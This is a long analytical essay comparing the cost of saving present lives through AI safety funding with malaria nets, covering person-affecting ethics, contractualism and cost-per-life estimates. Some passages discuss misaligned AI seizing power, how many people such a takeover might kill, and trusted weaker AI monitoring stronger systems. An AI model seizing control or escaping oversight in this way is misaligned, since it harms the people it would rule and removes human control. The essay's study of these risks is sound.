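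MacAskill also thought that a case based on survival would leave out other ways to lose a good future. People might succeed in making AI do what its owners want, and the owners might then use it to make bad values permanent. He believed that much of the future's expected value would be lost this way. No one alive today would have to die in such a future, so a near-termist who counts deaths would have no reason to pay to prevent it.

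One of his contingencies, a slowdown in AI progress, has not happened since 2022, but funding for work on AI risk has grown greatly. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation focused on the risks of superintelligent AI, and put its spending on them at under $30 million a year. They called this neglect crucial to their argument, and were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026 are more than 30 times that $30 million.

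A longtermist can accept a steep fall in returns, since even the most cautious estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's paper is 10¹⁴ future beings. A near-termist counts only people alive today and will reach the point of indifference much sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the stock of good projects has grown along with the money, which is hard to tell from spending figures. MacAskill's reply is a strong objection to merging the budgets permanently, but it gives a near-termist no reason to refuse a good AI grant today.

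### Whose deaths near-termists count

Step 3 looks like the safest part of the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ethics of existential risk* points out that even if future people do not matter, a catastrophe would cut short the life of everyone now living. Thornley writes in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that it is widely agreed that the interests of existing people give some reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

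Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, linked person-affecting views with what she called the "dismissive view" of extinction. As she presented it, someone who holds this view sees only the pain and suffering of the people who die, considers it only moderately bad, and concludes that very small risks of extinction are not worth much worry. She rejected the view herself. Its conclusion also depends on the risks being very small, so it would not follow for someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing eight billion people. That person should also count the years of life the victims lose, not just their pain.

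Holders of person-affecting views disagree about who counts, and this disagreement affects the case for funding AI safety differently from the case for funding malaria prevention. Thornley classifies the views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the ordinary way. Presentists treat everyone who does not yet exist as extra. Necessitarians treat people as extra only if their existence depends on the choice at hand, so a child who will be born whatever the donor does counts as much as an adult.

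Necessitarianism is harder to apply than it sounds, because a child's identity depends on which egg and sperm meet. Almost any large project soon changes who is born by changing when people meet and conceive. If a charity hands out bed nets in a village, most of the children conceived there a year later will not be the ones who would otherwise have been born. A "narrow" necessitarian counts only individuals who would exist in both outcomes, which excludes nearly all of these children and makes the view very close to presentism. A "wide" necessitarian pairs each child born in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, and counts every child who can be paired.

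The table shows what follows for an AI catastrophe in 30 years, a child not yet conceived who will be born late next year, and an AI that seizes power without killing anyone.

| Who counts | AI kills everyone in 30 years | A net saves a child born late next year | AI takes power and kills nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (presentism) | The lost years of today's people who would still be alive | Only the benefit to parents and others alive now | Only the harm to people alive today |
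| People who will exist regardless, by strict identity (narrow) | Almost the same as for a presentist | Almost the same as for a presentist | Almost the same as for a presentist |
| People who have a counterpart in either outcome (wide) | The lost years of everyone alive at that time | The child's whole life | The harm to everyone who lives under the AI, including later generations |
| Everyone who could ever live (total view) | Those lost years and all the lives that would have followed | The child's whole life | The harm to everyone who ever lives under it, and any good lives it prevents |

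The wide view suits Open Philanthropy's near-termists best, since they supported Target Malaria partly for the sake of children not yet born. Presentism, which counts only the welfare of people alive now, leaves those children out. As Greaves illustrates, it also gives no reason to prefer a future full of bliss to one full of misery. Few donors would accept that implication. Donors who adopt the wide view to avoid it will also count more of the victims of a late catastrophe, which strengthens step 3.

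Near-termists who give weight to animals face a separate difficulty. One reader of Alexander's post observed that if farmed animals suffer and most wild animals have bad lives, an event that ended all life might not lower total welfare much in the short term. Hardly anyone would treat this as a reason to welcome extinction, but some of the near-termist budget rests on a moral view that counts the effects on animals as well as the human deaths.

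### Why the date matters

A catastrophe matters less to a presentist the later it arrives. To illustrate how fast this concern shrinks, suppose a simplified population in which ages are spread evenly from 0 to 70 and everyone dies at exactly 70.

On average, people have 35 years left. After t years, the share of today's people who are still alive is 1 − t/70. The survivors are older, and they have on average 35 × (1 − t/70) years left. Multiplying the two and dividing by the original 35 gives the share of present people's remaining life-years that a catastrophe could still take:

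(1 − t/70)²

| Years until the catastrophe | Today's people still alive | Average years each has left | Share of life-years still at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35 | 100% |
| 10 | 86% | 30 | 73% |
| 30 | 57% | 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 29% | 10 | 8% |

Suppose eight billion people are spread evenly across ages 0 to 70, and each would otherwise die at 70. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe in 10 years by one percentage point then saves about 2.1 billion life-years in expectation. The same reduction for a catastrophe 50 years away saves about 230 million, a ninth as many. The real population has more children than old people, and many people live past 70, so the benefit declines more slowly than these figures suggest.

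The model also shows a problem with comparing costs per life. A baby saved from malaria by a net gains up to 70 years of life, while someone alive today who is saved from a catastrophe in 30 years gains 20 on average. If AI safety and nets saved present lives at the same price, nets would therefore buy up to three and a half times as many years. A donor who counts years rather than lives should switch to AI safety only if it costs considerably less per life.

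On the wide view, this decline does not occur. In the model, a newborn replaces each person who dies, so the population always has an average of 35 years left to live. A catastrophe in 50 years would take as many life-years as one tomorrow, about 12 times as many as a presentist would count for the later catastrophe.

Timelines matter less than estimates of the danger. If the catastrophe came in 2028, near the early end of current forecasts, 94% of the remaining life-years of people alive today would still be at stake. If it came in 2050, the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for very capable AI, 43% would be. The later date roughly halves the value a presentist would place on preventing the catastrophe, while the probabilities of catastrophe described earlier differ by a factor of more than 25.

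### An AI takeover that kills nobody

Many estimates of AI risk include scenarios in which humans lose control but nobody dies, so a donor who counts deaths among people alive today needs to know how likely an AI takeover would be to kill people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that if AI systems with the wrong goals took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive. He put the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

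Greenblatt doesn't expect everyone to die, mainly because keeping people alive would be a very small burden for a powerful AI. He estimated that it might slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore keep them alive. He weighed this against the possibilities that killing many people would help the AI win or keep power, that rival AIs would race to expand and let nobody slow them down, and that some AI would actively want people dead. He called his notes "low-effort" and very speculative. One reader who accepted the structure of the reasoning gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little.

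Greenblatt's figures imply that a 10% chance of takeover means about a 5% chance of death for a typical person alive at the time, so using the chance of takeover as the chance of death overstates the number of lives at stake by a factor of two. He thought the difference should hardly affect what most people do about AI risk. That is probably right for longtermists, since either outcome could ruin the long-run future. But the difference could change the decision of a near-termist who finds AI safety and bed nets close in value.

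Even if they survived, people now alive might lose political freedom or any say over their lives under the permanent rule of an AI, and a presentist would count that loss for as long as they lived. The loss might be small if the AI kept them healthy and comfortable. The potential loss is much larger for wide necessitarians. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* points out that an AI takeover need not reduce the number of beings who live in the future. If human generations continue under the AI in the same numbers as they would have without it, each of those people has a counterpart in the world where humans kept control, so a wide necessitarian must count every one of them. A takeover that killed no one could then matter more than extinction, because extinction removes all later generations from the comparison.

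### Donors who do not add up deaths

The argument so far assumes that a one-in-a-million reduction in everyone's risk is as good as 8,000 lives saved. Contractualists reject this kind of addition. They hold that an act is wrong if the agent could not justify it to each person it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of this view. In one of his examples, a technician named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon would free Jones however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

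Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, applies contractualism to philanthropy (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation). They use an "ex ante" version, in which a person's claim is stronger the more an act improves that person's prospects in advance. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and a rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, and helping Amy would save half a life. Fischer and his co-author think an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy, because her claim is 50 times stronger than anyone else's.

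Donors to AI safety are like someone who helps the 200. They slightly lower the risk of death for billions of people, while a gift of bed nets lowers it more for each of a few people. If a large project cuts everyone's chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 people alive today in expectation, but each person's claim to that help is very weak. People who do not yet exist have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to be born. The authors conclude that contractualists should generally favour the global poor, but they concede that contractualists should favour AI safety if AI is dangerous enough and donors can do enough about it.

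The comparison is closer than the examples suggest, because a net also reduces a person's risk only slightly. According to a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3% of people a year in the places where the Against Malaria Foundation works, and a net lasts about two years, so an ordinary recipient's chance of dying falls by at most about 0.6 percentage points. That is 60 times the 0.01 points in the example above, but people who think AI has a 10% chance of killing them could well believe that enough money would reduce that chance by more than 0.6 points.

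The verdict then depends on how much money the donor considers at once. A gift of $100,000 pays for perhaps one researcher for a year and could not plausibly lower anybody's risk from AI by half a percentage point. The same sum spent on nets gives each recipient the full benefit. But spending another $100 million on nets mostly gives the same small benefit to more people, while spending it on AI safety further lowers the risk to the same eight billion people. A contractualist might therefore reject each AI grant considered alone but approve the whole programme. Fischer agreed that these were the right probabilities to argue about, but he still expected nets to compare better because he was pessimistic about how far anyone can reduce the risk from AI.

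Some recipients of nets also gain far more than the average. In parts of Africa there are about 300 cases of malaria a year for every 1,000 people. If half of those with weak immune systems die when they catch it, a net might cut such a person's risk of death by about 15 percentage points, and no AI programme is likely to match that. But Fischer and his co-author allow contractualists to add up claims that are nearly equal in strength. They would let a rescuer save 1,000 people who each face a 49% risk rather than one person who faces a 50% risk. If AI safety cut everyone's risk by 0.5 points and nets cut each ordinary recipient's by 0.6, this kind of contractualist could side with the billions of people AI safety would help.

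The ex ante version also has a serious problem. A reader of *If contractualism, then AMF* described a case in which two missiles are coming and only one can be shot down. One will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The other will kill 1,000 unidentified people among the inhabitants of the world's large cities. Each city dweller's risk is tiny, so an ex ante contractualist must save Bob and let the 1,000 die. The reader thought this absurd. Donors who agree will want to give some weight to the number of people saved, and the more weight they give it, the closer they come to the ordinary calculation of cost per life saved.

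## What it costs to save a present life through AI safety and through malaria nets

A donor who counts only people now alive can compare AI safety with malaria nets by dividing what each costs by the number of deaths it is likely to prevent. For AI safety, the calculation is:

cost per present life saved = money spent ÷ (people alive × reduction in the chance that they die)

The reduction depends on how likely AI is to kill people and on how much of that risk the money removes. If each person has a 10% chance of being killed by AI and a programme removes a hundredth of that risk, the chance falls to 9.9%. Across eight billion people, that drop of 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation. The phrase "cuts the risk by 1%" could mean removing a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, which is ten times as much when the risk is 10%.

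In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander valued a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, and estimated that charities like those GiveWell recommends would need $30 million to save as many. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million to achieve such a small reduction. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities, and that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

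The forecaster Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, questioned both points in August 2022. He argued that small probabilities are unavoidable, because a day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably has some effect on the risk, and that effect must be tiny. Spending $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk is also the same rate as spending $3 billion for a reduction of one in ten thousand. That rate was only three times the highest that a proposed fund for such work aimed to pay. Lifland thought the figures were too rough for anyone to be confident of doing much better.

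These estimates often use basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or one in ten thousand. Lowering everyone's chance of dying by one basis point saves 800,000 people in expectation.

### What GiveWell pays to save a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life with the Against Malaria Foundation's nets at $5,500. A net costs about $6 to provide, so $5,500 pays for more than 900. The cost per life saved is much higher than the cost per net because most people who sleep under the nets would have survived without them. GiveWell estimates that the other three programmes on the list cost less per life saved, at $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

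These figures are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024, and individual grants vary a lot. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) gives the example of two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024. It expected one to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and the other for $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child cost twice as much.

The average cost per life saved can also differ from the cost of saving the next life. In an illustration from GiveWell, a charity spends $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. It then spends another $2 million where malaria is less common and saves 250 people at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is spent pays $8,000 per life.

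Something similar happens across all of GiveWell's giving. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that would do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and its average grant did about 16 times as much, so a grant that only just qualified was about half as good as the average. GiveWell expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time, and thinks this could happen quickly if it suddenly has much more money to direct. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is such an increase, so a very large donor would probably pay more than $5,500 to save a life.

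### Lewis's estimate for all extinction risks

In 2018, Lewis tried to quantify the value of reducing extinction risk on a person-affecting view. He knew of no earlier attempt.

He started with 7.6 billion people who had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or about 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year if the risk is constant. He also borrowed an assumption from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity that spending $1 billion a year would cut the risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99% over the century.

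Simple multiplication then gives 247,000 years of life per $1 billion. Lewis used a range of values for his inputs and got an expected number of about 330,000 years, or roughly $3,000 per year of life. His headline figure is a mean cost of $9,200 per year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher because the cost per year is very high in scenarios where the money achieves very little, and these pull up the average. For a donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation, the relevant figure is $3,000.

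Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was good value, but unlikely to be the best value for people who hold this view. At nearly $10,000 per year of life, it compared badly with the best global health work, though well with extra health care in rich countries. If $5,500 spent on nets saves a small child who lives for another 55 years, each year of life costs $100.

But Lewis's 1% covers extinction from every cause, and many people now think AI alone is far more dangerous than that. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, divided evenly over the next 20 years. The yearly risk is then 0.5%, 50 times what Lewis assumes. If his other assumptions still hold, his mean cost falls to about $180 per year of life, and the lower figure of $3,000 falls to about $60. The $100 for nets lies between the two. As Lewis pointed out, a person can therefore reject his conclusion without disagreeing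 with him about ethics. They may disagree only about the size of the danger, or about how easily money can reduce it.

### Lifland's estimate of $375

Lifland tested the claim, made by Alexander and others, that existential risk deserves priority even if future people do not matter. For AI, he used a guess that 80,000 Hours had published several years earlier, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, took a total risk of 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, and read "1%" as a hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, $3 billion saves eight million people at $375 each. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost is $37.50 each.

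His other estimates used the same formula where they could.

| Use of the money | Sum | Effect | People at risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion | Removes 1% of a 10% risk | 8 billion | $375 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $250 billion | Removes 1% of a 3% risk | 8 billion | $104,000, which he lowered to $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion | Removes 1% of a 40% risk | 5 billion | $1,250 |
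| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion | Lowers the risk by one basis point | 8 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| Farm animal welfare | – | – | – | $450 for the equivalent of a human life |
| GiveWell's charities | – | – | – | $4,500 |

The table's estimates depend heavily on judgement. For pandemics, the paper Lifland used gives a cost of about $104,000 per life, based on assumptions described there as conservative, and he chose a figure about a hundred times lower. The figure for farm animals depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. One reader thought Lifland's source had used almost the lowest plausible value for this, and that work on factory farming might be 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than work on existential risk.

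In this table, saving a present life costs 12 times as much through GiveWell's charities as through AI safety. Lifland still described the two as approximately equal, because his estimates were so fragile that he treated anything within a factor of 10 to 100 as roughly equal. He concluded that a person might need to care about future people to give AI strong priority.

He also found it suspicious that people who care about future generations as much as the present one, and people who do not care about them at all, were both being advised to work on existential risk. People chose this cause largely for its effect on an enormous number of future lives, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were also the cheapest way to prevent deaths today. Its supporters may have already made up their minds and been less critical of arguments that agreed with them. Lewis had written in 2018 that such a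 result should make people suspicious.

Linch Zhang, who had proposed the fund in the fourth row of the table, was less surprised. He argued that GiveWell had looked for programmes with a large body of evidence, while people who work on existential risk were willing to consider very uncertain and strange ideas. A wider search may well find cheaper ways to save lives, but it is also more likely to turn up projects that look cheap only because somebody has overestimated them. Such mistakes are harder to catch when the evidence is weaker.

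People at Open Philanthropy took different views of Lifland's figures. Dustin Moskovitz suggested on Twitter that being "merely" 4 to 20 times better than the alternatives would hardly be a decisive point against work on existential risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants there, agreed that this followed from Lifland's numbers, but he thought 80,000 Hours had substantially overestimated what money could do about AI, given the projects available to fund. He said a donor might need to value future people for AI safety to beat bed nets. Berger was also sceptical about tractability. Their doubts help explain how Open Philanthropy could take AI risk seriously in 2022 without moving its near-termist money into AI safety.

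### Guesses about how much risk money removes

Lifland's range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk in general is based on a funding target, not on what any project has achieved. Zhang's fund was meant to look for projects that could lower existential risk by one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. One reader objected that naming a price does not show that anybody can deliver at it. GiveWell could announce that it wanted charities that save a life for $500, but that would not create any.

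Zhang replied that the money might still save present lives more cheaply than global health does, but he acknowledged that his figures came largely from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, followed by a few days of less careful thought and conversation. By comparison, GiveWell reports more than 70,000 hours of research a year. Zhang also had in mind measures to help survivors rebuild civilisation, and these would not save most of the people alive when a catastrophe struck.

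NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, uses headphones to explain the difference between value and price. Good headphones improve his mood and work so much that he would pay $6,000 for them if he had to. But excellent ones cost less than $500, so a shopper who treats $6,000 as a reasonable price will waste a lot of money.

He reports that Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. A grant that barely met that standard would save present lives at $25,000 each, more than four times the cost of saving a life with nets. A near-termist who judges grants by deaths averted should turn it down, though a longtermist could approve it.

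NunoSempere also estimated what AI safety research actually costs per basis point. He published the work in July 2026, but he had done it several years earlier, so it does not reflect the recent growth in spending. He began with the whole AI safety community and made four assumptions:

- it has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points
- it has between 300 and 10,000 members
- each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
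- they have worked in the field for an average of 3 to 7 years

His model divides the community's total cost by the reduction in risk to get $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is about $2 to $1,600 per present life saved. Even the higher figure is well below the cost of saving a life with nets.

The result depends on the first assumption, which is a guess. NunoSempere chose the lower limit because he thought the community's effect was not completely insignificant, and the upper limit because he was sure the true figure was below 5%. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, thought the community might be smaller than he assumed and might have reduced the risk by more. His figures also describe the average effect of past work, which may be very different from the effect of the next grant.

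He counted only the good the community has done, although he thought its overall effect might be harmful. Warnings that AI will be powerful can attract people who want that power. He noted that the rationality community, an online movement with close ties to AI safety, had a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even a moderate chance of doing harm greatly raises the cost of saving a life. Suppose an AI safety grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a certain amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only a fifth as much as if it were certain to help, so each life saved costs five times as much. If the two chances are equal, the grant saves nobody in expectation. Nets may help less than a donor hopes, but there is much less doubt about whether they help at all.

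### What the next billion dollars buys

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calculated in a 2021 newsletter that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do if it cost less than $234 billion. His figure corresponds to saving 1% of 7.8 billion people at $3,000 each. With eight billion people and nets at $5,500 per life, the limit is now $440 billion.

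Todd thought $234 billion could probably reduce the risk by that much. Ord put existential risk before 2100 at 16%, and the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the most important work to reduce it. Todd suggested the first percentage point of reduction might cost only $10 billion, which is $125 per present life saved if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

Todd was more worried about later spending, and guessed that the next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more. He also expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, and perhaps hundreds of billions, on existential risk over the next few decades. A new donation would add to that total, so he thought each dollar would probably achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar of the first billion. If the first lives cost $125 each to save, later ones would cost $1,250 to $12,500. The $5,500 for nets falls within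 this range, and Todd accepted that a strict near-termist could easily prefer nets.

Lifland's $375 estimate has the same problem. Todd's best guess and Open Philanthropy's default assumption were both that returns are logarithmic, which means the cost of saving one more life rises in proportion to total spending. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2026 are expected to be about 12 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. If spending across the whole field grew by the same factor and nothing else changed, the $375 would have become about $4,600, erasing almost all of AI safety's advantage over nets.

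Researchers can now study far more capable systems than existed in 2021, and organisations that were new then have had time to train staff. These changes may have created good projects that nobody could have funded earlier. Lifland also doubted that the first donors had found many easy wins, because the field was so young that researchers had not settled on a common approach. He was unsure whether past efforts, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm. Later donations could therefore do more good than early ones if the early money was poorly spent.

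Nets also become less cost-effective as spending grows, but GiveWell can estimate how quickly from data on malaria deaths and delivery costs. Funders of AI safety have to rely mostly on a rule of thumb that returns are logarithmic. Even if they are right that returns diminish, they may be badly wrong about how much returns have already fallen.

### How much risk $1 billion would have to remove

Nobody knows how much of the risk from AI a given sum would remove, so the table shows what share each sum would have to remove to save present lives at the same cost as nets. At $5,500 per life, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 182,000 people.

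| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| 3% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The first row uses the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, and the second uses the median AI expert's. The third row could also represent a 10% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity. The last row uses the total risk Lifland assumed.

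80,000 Hours guesses that $3 billion would remove 1% of the risk, or about 0.33% per $1 billion. At that rate, saving a life through AI safety costs much less than through nets in every row except the first. But if each dollar now achieves only a twelfth as much, because spending has grown twelvefold, $1 billion removes less than 0.03% of the risk. AI safety then costs slightly less per life than nets if the risk is 10%, and more if it is 5%. A superforecaster and someone who puts the risk at 10% could therefore agree completely about the quality of the research and still disagree about whether to fund it.

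Age makes the requirement stricter for donors who count years of life and care only about people alive today. A reader of Lifland's post pointed out that his estimates ignored this. In the simplified population described earlier, $1 billion has to remove about three times the share in the table if the catastrophe is 10 years away, and about six times if it is 30 years away. At a 10% risk, the 30-year requirement is about 0.14%. The original guess of 0.33% still meets it, but a twelfth of that guess does not.

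The table leaves out any lives that the same work saves in smaller disasters. Another of Lifland's readers thought this was an important benefit of preparing for pandemics, because research on vaccine technology also helped against COVID-19. The reader was less confident that work on AI would have similar benefits.

No experiment could confirm that a programme had met these requirements. If the risk is 10%, a donor who spends $1 billion on AI safety only needs to reduce it to about 9.998% to match malaria nets. Because this change is so small, it is easy to believe that $1 billion could achieve it, but the donor could never tell from the outcome whether the money had done ten times as much or nothing.

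### Short timelines raise the danger but limit what money can do

If transformative AI arrives soon, the danger to people alive today may be greater, but donations have less time to reduce it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, examines this trade-off in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it presents as a rough note. The note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

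Forethought expects a higher risk of AI takeover in the earliest scenario. Progress would probably be faster once AI could do the research, and governments and companies would have less time to react. Developers would also have less chance to use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Fewer people would have taken the danger seriously by then, so more of the best opportunities to reduce it might still be open.

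However, donors may find it hard to use those opportunities, because it takes time to set up organisations and train researchers. Forethought thinks that if AI research is automated by 2027, the field will probably be short of skilled people, and that it will be difficult to find projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. With more time, donors could build up organisations gradually. They might also be able to pay for many AI workers, which could be much easier than hiring people because a system that can do a job can be copied as often as needed. But governments and other donors would also have longer to act, which would leave less for any one donor to do.

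Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves the most if timelines are between 2 and 10 years. It says experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the shorter end of that range, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

Part of this conclusion rests on the value of the long-run future, which a near-termist may leave out. Two of Forethought's researchers each estimated how well the future would go if humanity avoided a takeover. One thought it would be worth 29% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and the other said 54%. Their reasons included a greater danger, if automation came earlier, that a handful of people would seize control of the world. They were not confident in these numbers and wrote that they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

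A presentist would ignore this difference and would also take into account that today's people will be older in 2035. In the simplified population, a catastrophe one year from now would take about 28% more of their remaining years than one nine years from now. These two adjustments make the 2027 scenario roughly 1.7 to 2 times as important, relative to 2035, as it is in Forethought's comparison. A presentist should therefore give more attention to very short timelines than Forethought advises, provided donations can still fund useful work.

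That condition matters more than the adjustments. Suppose a donor shortens their timelines and raises their estimate of the danger from 5% to 10%. If each dollar still removes the same share of the danger, it saves twice as many people. But if spending in a hurry means each dollar removes less than half the share it did before, AI safety has become a worse use of money, even though AI has become more dangerous. Coefficient Giving's $352 million of AI commitments in August 2026 shows that the field can now take in large sums quickly, but not how much the last dollars will reduce the risk, and the total is still far short of tens of billions.

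### Whether nets also affect the distant future

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, challenge longtermists' usual assumption that malaria nets, unlike efforts to prevent extinction, do little for the distant future. They accept for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, and ask what standard economic models imply about the size of future populations.

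The main measure is the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster removes, divided by the percentage of present lives it removes. For extinction, both are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population later recovers, it removes much less than 10% of all present and future lives, so the ratio is below 1. The usual case for prioritizing extinction prevention depends on such a recovery.

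Alexandrie and Eden find that only one of their three models, the Malthusian model, clearly predicts that the population will recover after a disaster. In that model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the numbers recover. In the second model, social norms determine family size, and a population that loses 10% of its people stays 10% smaller than it would have been. In the third, the Barro-Becker model, parents choose between children and other uses of their time and money. A disaster makes workers scarce and raises wages, so people can afford more children but lose more income by taking time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people eventually reduces the population by an even larger percentage.

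The same reasoning suggests that saving lives today could permanently increase the population. In the Barro-Becker model, this also requires extra capital, because otherwise each worker would have less. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that nets save a life for $5,000 and that the world has about $40,000 of capital per person, so saving a life and providing the capital costs $45,000. If the future will contain 10²⁴ people, they calculate that $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion future lives. The same sum spent on biosecurity saves 200 million, according to an estimate they take from Greaves and MacAskill.

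That comparison depends on a very pessimistic view of what money can do to prevent extinction. The biosecurity estimate is about $60 million per present life saved. At Lifland's estimate of $375, AI safety would beat the combination of nets and capital by a factor of 120 in the same model. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that their result requires the model to hold indefinitely. They offer the calculation only to show that preventing extinction may not be the only way to affect the distant future, and don't ask readers to take the figures literally.

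Their argument matters more for how far longtermists and near-termists disagree than for how a near-termist values nets, since near-termists already count the lives that nets save today. If social norms determine family size, saving 1% of the people now alive adds about 1% to the number who live later, whether the money goes to nets or to preventing extinction. Both kinds of donor should then choose whichever saves present lives more cheaply. If populations recover from losses smaller than extinction, nets have little effect on how many people live later, and a longtermist has reason to choose AI safety even when it costs many times more per present life saved.

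## What governments would pay to protect people now alive

A government that protects only its own citizens can justify paying far more to save a life than a donor who could buy malaria nets instead. US agencies generally treat a rule as worthwhile if it prevents an American's death for less than about $10 million. Some economists and philosophers have used that figure to argue that governments should spend very large sums on AI safety even if they give no weight to future generations.

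### The value of a statistical life

Economists call the $10 million a value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person, or what the rescue would cost.

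Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by studying their behavior. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The U.S. Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* raises the figure in step with real incomes, so the usual $10 million is somewhat low for Americans today.

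To judge a rule, an agency multiplies this value by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent, and compares the result with the rule's cost. If the deaths would occur years from now, the agency also discounts the benefit by a few per cent for each year of delay.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for public spending

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply this test to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. (Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy.) They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a disaster would kill at least five in every nine people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly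 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The table compares their most cautious assumptions with the ones they find more reasonable.

| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the decade's risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of an American life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
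| Yearly discount | 7% | 3% |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even on the cautious assumptions. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is more than the whole cost.

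The weakest figure is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that each fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Even preventing it in one would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and a reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

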